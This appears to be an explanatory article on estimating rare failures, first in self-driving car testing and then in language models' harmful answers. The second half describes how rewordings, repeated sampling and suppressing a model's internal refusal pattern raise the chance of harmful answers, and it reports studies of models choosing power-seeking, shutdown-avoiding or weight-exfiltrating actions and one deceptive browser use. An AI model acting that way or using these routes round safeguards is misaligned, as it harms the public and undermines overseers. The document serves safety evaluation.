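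A smaller part of the testing used real cars. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, both mounted on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over. It passed all five cases of each scenario. If those cases were independent random trials, they would support only a failure rate below about 45% in each scenario. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the real track among virtual vehicles and had several virtual crashes, including one with a car that ran a red light. The researchers presented these tests as demonstrations of the method, not full assessments of the cars.

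### Finding failures without measuring their frequency

Simulators are also useful for debug testing. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for failures in the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck, conducted with engineers from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while perception errors make the truck misjudge the vehicle's position. At 50 metres, a typical error along the road is two metres.

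They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

- Random testing draws each error from the assumed distribution.
- Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors one moment at a time. The algorithm receives a penalty if the truck doesn't crash, and smaller penalties for using unlikely errors.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, trains a generative model on them, and repeats.

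| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs after training | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | About 3% |
| Computing cost per collision | No collisions | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Kinds of failure | None found | Mostly one pattern | More varied, with likelier errors |

Even counting the 1,000 training runs that each of the two search methods used, each found collisions within 1,300 runs, while random testing found none in 2,000. This is good evidence that such searches work on commercial software, whereas researchers had mostly tried them on much weaker systems. A simple driving model that Warner and colleagues used for comparison crashed in 40% of random runs.

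The random runs support a crash rate below about 0.15% of cut-ins, even with the assumed errors, compared with 94.6% in the search. Estimating the natural rate from the search results would require weighting each collision by the ratio of its natural probability to its probability under the search. The paper doesn't report such an estimate, although its title refers to importance sampling. A weighted estimate from adaptive stress testing would probably be too low, because the algorithm mostly repeated one kind of failure and would have missed the contribution of others.

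The assumed errors are also a poor basis for estimating a frequency. Warner and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a sensor may do, and the model draws a new error at each moment. In such a model, the chance that ten errors in a row all exceed one standard deviation in the same direction is about one in 100 million. If dirt on a lens caused a lasting error of that size, the chance could be closer to one in six. The model can therefore greatly underestimate the danger of a persistent error, even if it limits the size of each error.

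Weighting also helps with collisions that no driver could avoid. Four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling were unavoidable by Warner and colleagues' measure, because the truck would have needed more braking power than it had. Li and colleagues complain that many tests of driverless cars include impossible situations and so reject cars unfairly. A simple count of failures can make any car look very unsafe if the search concentrates on such situations. A weighted estimate counts an unavoidable collision only as often as it would happen on the road, and the human crash rate used for comparison includes unavoidable collisions too.

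Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, search for crashes in simulated traffic and penalise unrealistic behaviour to try to keep the crashes plausible. They feed the crashes they find back into the car's training. The penalty makes the crashes more useful to learn from, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on real roads.

### When the weights mislead

The worked example is unusually simple because every crash has the same weight. In the 2023 highway test, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic as in ordinary simulation, but the number of runs needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The test needed 91,000 runs. With equal weights it would have needed about 9,400, so variation in the weights made it about ten times as long. Liu and Feng warn that in complex traffic the variance can become so large that importance sampling loses much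 of its advantage.

A few crashes may then make up most of the estimate. If a test produces 40 crashes and one has 100 times the weight of each of the others, that crash accounts for 72% of the estimated rate. Testers should report the largest weights as well as the total, so readers can see when this has happened.

Overlooking a danger causes a more serious problem. Suppose the car in the worked example also crashes once in 100,000 ordinary runs because of debris falling from lorries, so that its true crash rate is 2 in 100,000. A tester who raises only the frequency of cut-ins and does 800 runs has about a 0.4% chance of seeing a debris crash. Otherwise, the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a margin of error that looks good. If a debris crash does appear, its weight is about 2 and the estimate jumps to more than 100 times the true rate. Statisticians call the method unbiased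 because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester usually does the test only once.

Feng and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023. In one variant of their system, the network that controlled the traffic learned only from runs using its current behaviour. It caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but in tests it underestimated the car's crash rate. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed pattern of behaviour that kept exploring other possibilities.

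The share of natural behaviour, *ε*, protects against the same problem. If *ε* is 0.5, every natural manoeuvre keeps at least half its usual probability, so no single alteration can have a weight above 2, and no danger in the traffic model disappears completely. But a danger half as common as usual is still very hard to find. In the 2021 tests, the best value of *ε* was 0.5 for one car and 0.3 for the other, and Feng and colleagues recommended 0.5 as a safe choice.

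Testers can also improve their guesses about what is dangerous. The crash chances in the second step come from a stand-in model, because the testers treat the car's own software as a black box. If the stand-in brakes well for debris and the real car does not, the system will not make debris more common. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) updates the stand-in during testing as results from the real system come in, and continues to draw some scenarios from natural traffic. If a failure search found that the car hits debris, testers could also add debris to the test distribution and measure how much it contributes to the crash rate.

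The weights of all the runs, with and without crashes, should average about 1, which provides a simple check on the arithmetic. In the worked example, half the runs have a weight of 1/5,000 and half a weight of almost exactly 2. An average well below 1 would mean that the test had left out a substantial part of natural traffic. The check can't detect a missing danger that occurs once in 100,000 runs, because its absence would lower the average only to 0.99999.

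### Checking simulated traffic against reality

Even perfect weights only convert the results back to *p*, the frequencies in the traffic model. If the model has one dangerous cut-in per 10,000 runs and the real frequency is one in 2,000, the estimated crash rate will be one-fifth of the real rate, no matter how many runs the tester does.

Traffic models are weakest in dangerous encounters, where accuracy matters most. For the 2021 system, the researchers took 186 million data points from recordings of highway driving, but these included only about 14,000 lane changes, and few of those can have been dangerous. The recordings also covered only dry roads in daylight. The model assigned zero probability to any manoeuvre that never appeared in the relevant recordings, so importance sampling cannot produce it.

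The 2026 system simulates human errors to try to fill this gap. With these errors, the simulated drivers at Mcity crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types is close to that in the city of Ann Arbor. These similarities are limited evidence that the errors are realistic, because the researchers adjusted them to match crash statistics. Different combinations of errors could produce the same totals but expose a driverless car to different dangers. A stronger test would be to tune the errors in one city and see whether the model predicts the crashes in another.

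Crash-rate estimates for the same family of software have varied widely. The number of ordinary tests that Feng and colleagues calculated for Autoware at Mcity in 2023 implies about 1.4 crashes per million tests, while the 2026 estimate is about 3,000 per million miles. The length of a test is unlikely to explain this gap. The software, route and traffic model all changed between the two assessments, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A regulator would need to know that before relying on either figure.

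Tests with real cars can correct some of the simulator's errors. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a family of methods that estimate the difference between simulated and real results and adjust for it. For example, a simulator might predict a crash in 10% of dangerous cut-ins. Testers stage 100 of these on a track with a soft dummy car and simulate the same 100. If the real car hits the dummy in every case where the simulated car crashes and in five more, the corrected rate is 15%, give or take about four percentage points.

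Mahboob and colleagues propose another method for using imperfect simulators. Before each real trial, the algorithm uses simulations to bet on whether the result will be above or below the average so far. The larger the bet, the more weight it gives the real result. If its imaginary winnings grow, the simulations are providing useful information. The researchers demonstrated the method on legged robots and a robot arm. It would be harder to apply to crashes in everyday traffic, because almost every real trial would end safely and the algorithm would have little to bet on.

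Track tests can't show how often other drivers cut in, so testers should check that frequency separately against recordings from the roads where the car will drive. Even a fleet that has never had a serious crash will have recorded many cut-ins.

### Generated driving scenes

The crash rate for Autoware does not include crashes caused by perception errors, one of the main causes of trouble for driverless cars. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact position of every other vehicle, so it could not mistake a child for a shadow or lose sight of a car in glare. To test perception, a simulator has to produce realistic sensor data as well as realistic behaviour.

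Waymo and other developers are working on this with world models, AI systems that learn from recordings to generate driving scenes and predict how they will develop. A tester could take a recording of a clear road and have the model generate the same road in snow, or with a fallen tree across it. The car's software would then have to detect the tree in the generated images before deciding what to do. Liu and colleagues suggest adding world models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos to their own tests, especially for cars in which one network handles everything from images to steering. They also hope that world models will improve the behaviour of simulated drivers, but say that imitating people accurately over long periods is still a significant challenge.

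A generated scene can look convincing but misrepresent what a sensor would record. A tree might reflect too little light, or snow might fall without sticking to the camera. Testers can compare a detector's mistakes on real scenes with its mistakes on generated copies, but only for conditions that someone has recorded. For rarer conditions, they rely on the world model to extrapolate. Some weather models extrapolated poorly to hurricanes stronger than those in their training data.

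As with staged hazards, Waymo could calculate a crash rate from its results in generated scenes only if it knew how often its cars encounter fallen trees in snow and whether they detect real trees as reliably as generated ones.

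## Language models and harmful answers too rare for a test set to show

Waymo's cars meet a few thousand stopped school buses a week, but people send language models billions of prompts a day. A failure far too rare to appear in a test can therefore happen every day once the model is in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that developers usually test for a harmful behaviour with hundreds or thousands of prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10 million answers. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures, and by the zero-failure bound, that result supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a billion prompts a day, the model would give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day, but the test result would be compatible with up to about 300,000 failures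 a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at this scale.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A language model writes an answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time.

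A failure may be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it, or because the model seldom gives that answer to a common prompt. Suppose Model A fails only on one prompt in a million, but always fails on that one, while Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any prompt. A test of 10,000 random prompts, with one answer to each, would miss the failure 99% of the time in either model. Repeating one ordinary prompt a million times would reveal the failure in Model B about 63% of the time, but almost never in Model A.

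Most safety tests vary the prompt and take only one or a few answers to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead put each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small, openly available models 10,000 times.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random ones |
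|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who took only the most likely answers would have recorded one failure for Olmo, but the repeated test produced harmful answers to 56 requests. The percentages are weak evidence about the leading chatbots, which are much larger and have more safeguards.

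### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to forecast failures that do not occur in the test at all. It has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that one answer shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, software can calculate *p* directly from the model's word probabilities. Otherwise, testers have to ask many times and count.
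2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line at the top: log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*. Fit *a* and *b* to the ten scores.
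4. Extend the line. One prompt in *n* scores above the point where *S* = 1/*n*, which is

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting this score back gives exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))), the forecast elicitation probability of the worst prompt among *n*. The paper's formula for *Q*(*n*) contains log *n* − *b*, which doesn't follow from the previous line and appears to be a slip.

Because the line is straight, log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. In this invented example, that proportion is a quarter.

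| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5, or 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−2.5, or 1 in 340 | Forecast |

One answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly include nothing harmful. The probabilities behind those answers still indicate a risk of harmful ones, much as near misses can indicate a risk of collision.

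The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold and the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

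Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour, using Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they measured the probability of specific harmful statements about ten chemical and nine biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For misaligned actions, they used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and moving the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. For these questions, they varied the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as medical assistant.

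They forecast from small sets of prompts and checked the forecasts against larger sets. They fitted a line to the top ten scores and, for comparison, a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
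| Misuse: worst prompt | 50 | 240 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of any harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: worst prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 11 | 12,500 |

For the worst misuse prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the typical error was a factor of 50, the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Accuracy improved with larger tests, and 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The line gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

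The worst-prompt forecasts for misaligned actions look far more accurate, probably because many of those probabilities were already large, which left little room for error. It is also unclear how well a multiple-choice answer predicts what a model would do when it can take actions.

A test for one specific statement can miss answers that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each question 100 or 500 times and counted the answers containing a keyword that suggested such instructions. Forecasts for the worst prompt in a larger set were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but these sets had at most 10,000 prompts.

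None of the checks involved a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale because it only requires extending the same line somewhat further. That is a reasonable hope if the line stays straight, but their experiments cannot show that it does.

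### Estimating the chance of an unlikely answer

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for each test prompt, which is slow to estimate by plain sampling. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 sampled answers will include none.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the method traffic researchers use to make dangerous cut-ins common. They run an altered copy of the model that answers harmful requests more often, then weight each harmful answer by the original's probability of producing it divided by the copy's. Both probabilities are easy to calculate from the models' word probabilities. The researchers make the copy without retraining, by finding a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanies refusals and partly suppressing it.

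If the alteration is too strong, the copy generates answers that the original would hardly ever produce, and the weights vary greatly. The researchers therefore blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or use the copy to generate only the first few words and the original to generate the rest. An answer's weight is the product of its words' weights, as with successive manoeuvres in simulated traffic, so switching back to the original keeps most of those factors at exactly 1.

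The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It could also estimate how likely harmless prompts were to produce flattery or invented facts.

The comparison is weak at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain answers per request, which would contain only about one harmful answer at a rate of one in 10,000. They left out requests whose plain answers included no harmful ones. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low for any feasible amount of plain sampling to confirm.

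Small changes in wording had a large effect. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles the topic.

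To see whether estimates for many wordings could predict the risk from new ones, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% as the test and 70% as the deployment. If a share *F* of test prompts have an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

1 − *F*^*n*

This predicted the risk in the larger set well, but the test was fairly easy because each request had 25 rewordings, and nearly every request in the deployment set also had some rewordings in the test set. Holding back all the rewordings of some requests would have better tested the predictions on new topics. The formula also gives zero for any threshold above the highest test result, so it cannot replace the extended line when the deployment is much larger than the test.

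The two methods work well together, because importance sampling can provide the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues found computationally demanding to measure. Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can use it only if the model's weights are public or the developer helps.

### When the line bends or the prompts change

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on prompts written by real people and marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Such errors are a serious problem because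 the method is meant to extrapolate much further. Prompts that one AI model writes from one set of instructions are probably more alike than prompts from thousands of people, which may be why the earlier results were better.

The forecast can fail because the trend changes beyond the test data, or because the test lacks a type of prompt entirely. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model guards a password and 0.32% of prompts are unusually good at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts could not predict how the model would respond to these rare ones.

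A test set can miss rare harmful answers even when its prompts resemble real ones on average. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

They propose training the model until its riskiest responses follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. This reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password example and about threefold on the toxic prompts. A developer who does this needs a separate safety check, because a model trained to improve a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

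For more common failures, there is better evidence that future prompts resemble past ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which a new model answers prompts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Across 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate that changes in the prompts alone would have made forecasts for GPT-5.4 wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest actual error was for one deceptive use of a web browser. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real tools.

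OpenAI does not expect replaying conversations to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A million replayed conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines much lower rates, from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, in very small models. Methods that search for prompts leading to a chosen output often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead divided the path to a rare output into more likely steps. If there are six steps and each has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the output has a one-in-a-million chance. Their method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates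 were penalized more.

### Graders that make more mistakes than the model

People cannot read millions of answers, so testers usually have another language model, called a grader, label each one as harmful or harmless. Let *θ* be the true share of harmful answers, *r* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels as harmful. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the measured rate as

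*rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

They work at Pinterest, where the same problem arises in measuring how often users see forbidden content. The table shows the formula's results for a million answers and a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000.

| True rate of harm | Harmful answers caught | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 1 in 100 |
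| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 1 in 527 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 991 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.09 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last two models differ a hundredfold in how often they give harmful answers, but their measured rates are almost the same. Testing more answers would only give a more precise estimate of the grader's false-alarm rate.

If the tester knows *r* and *f*, a standard correction recovers the true rate:

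*θ* = (measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, together with a confidence interval. At low rates, however, the tester must know *f* extremely precisely. In the third row, a tester who believes that *f* is 0.09% instead of 0.1% gets an estimate 12 times too high, and one who believes it is 0.11% gets a negative rate. Even to show that *f* is below one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 answers known to be harmless, with no false alarms among them.

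Having people check every answer that the grader flags is usually more practical. In the example, that means reading about 1,000 answers out of a million. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that handle transactions, describes a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. On one set of conversations, it reported no failures. A failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people also label a sample of the answers it passed.

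Grader error could also affect the results for the five open models. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would still have at least one flagged in 10,000 tries. Olmo's result suggests that the grader did better than this. Even if all of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, the grader would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 18% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, far below the 74% observed. Most of Llama's failures therefore appear to be real, if the grader is equally reliable for both models.

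Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the grader would label an answer harmful. An estimate of 5 in a trillion reflects the actual rate of harmful answers only if the grader makes almost no mistakes on that prompt.

### People who look for failures

A failure rate describes how often people encounter failures by chance. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries, someone who asks once will almost certainly not get them, but a program that sends the same request 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting them at least once.

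Rewording the request can be much quicker than repeating the original wording. With 100 tries per request, Angell and colleagues got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 11% of requests using the original wording and 61% using the most effective rewording. Someone who didn't know which rewording was most effective could make 100 tries with each of the 25, or 2,500 in total.

The rarity of a prompt offers little protection once somebody has found it. Suppose ordinary users would send a particular odd prompt once in 10 billion prompts, or about once every ten days at a billion prompts a day. If one person discovers that it defeats the model's safeguards and posts it online, 10,000 people might send it the next day. The prompt would then be 100,000 times as common, with no change to the model. A hard winter can also change the operating profile for a car by putting more ice on the roads, but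 hostile users choose prompts specifically because the model handles them badly.

For these users, the effort needed to get a harmful answer is a more useful measure than its frequency. The misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues are easiest to interpret this way. They generated their prompts with a program that writes attempts to extract dangerous information, so *n* is the number of attempts by somebody with a similar program, not the number of prompts from the public. They also assumed that attackers do not learn from failed attempts. An attacker who does learn would probably need fewer.

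Replayed conversations may underrepresent hostile users. OpenAI's sample excluded Temporary Chats and conversations from people who do not let the company use their data to improve its models. Someone seeking help with a crime might well choose those settings.

Developers therefore also do debug testing, which they call red-teaming. People or programs try many prompts and refine the promising ones, which can expose failures that a random sample would miss. Forecasts can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, or 79% when the results differed by a factor of more than 100. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

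A search for harmful answers cannot show how often ordinary users will encounter the ones it finds. If a red team succeeds in 40 of 1,000 attempts, the 4% rate reflects that team's methods. Converting it to a real frequency would require knowing the probability that a creative person would think of each prompt. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter and may miss important ones by looking in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing is therefore limited evidence of safety.

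A red team can still measure effort by recording how many attempts each success takes, and can measure it again after a repair. If the typical number rises from 50 to 5,000, the red team's methods now take about 100 times as much effort, but the repair may not have made other methods any harder.
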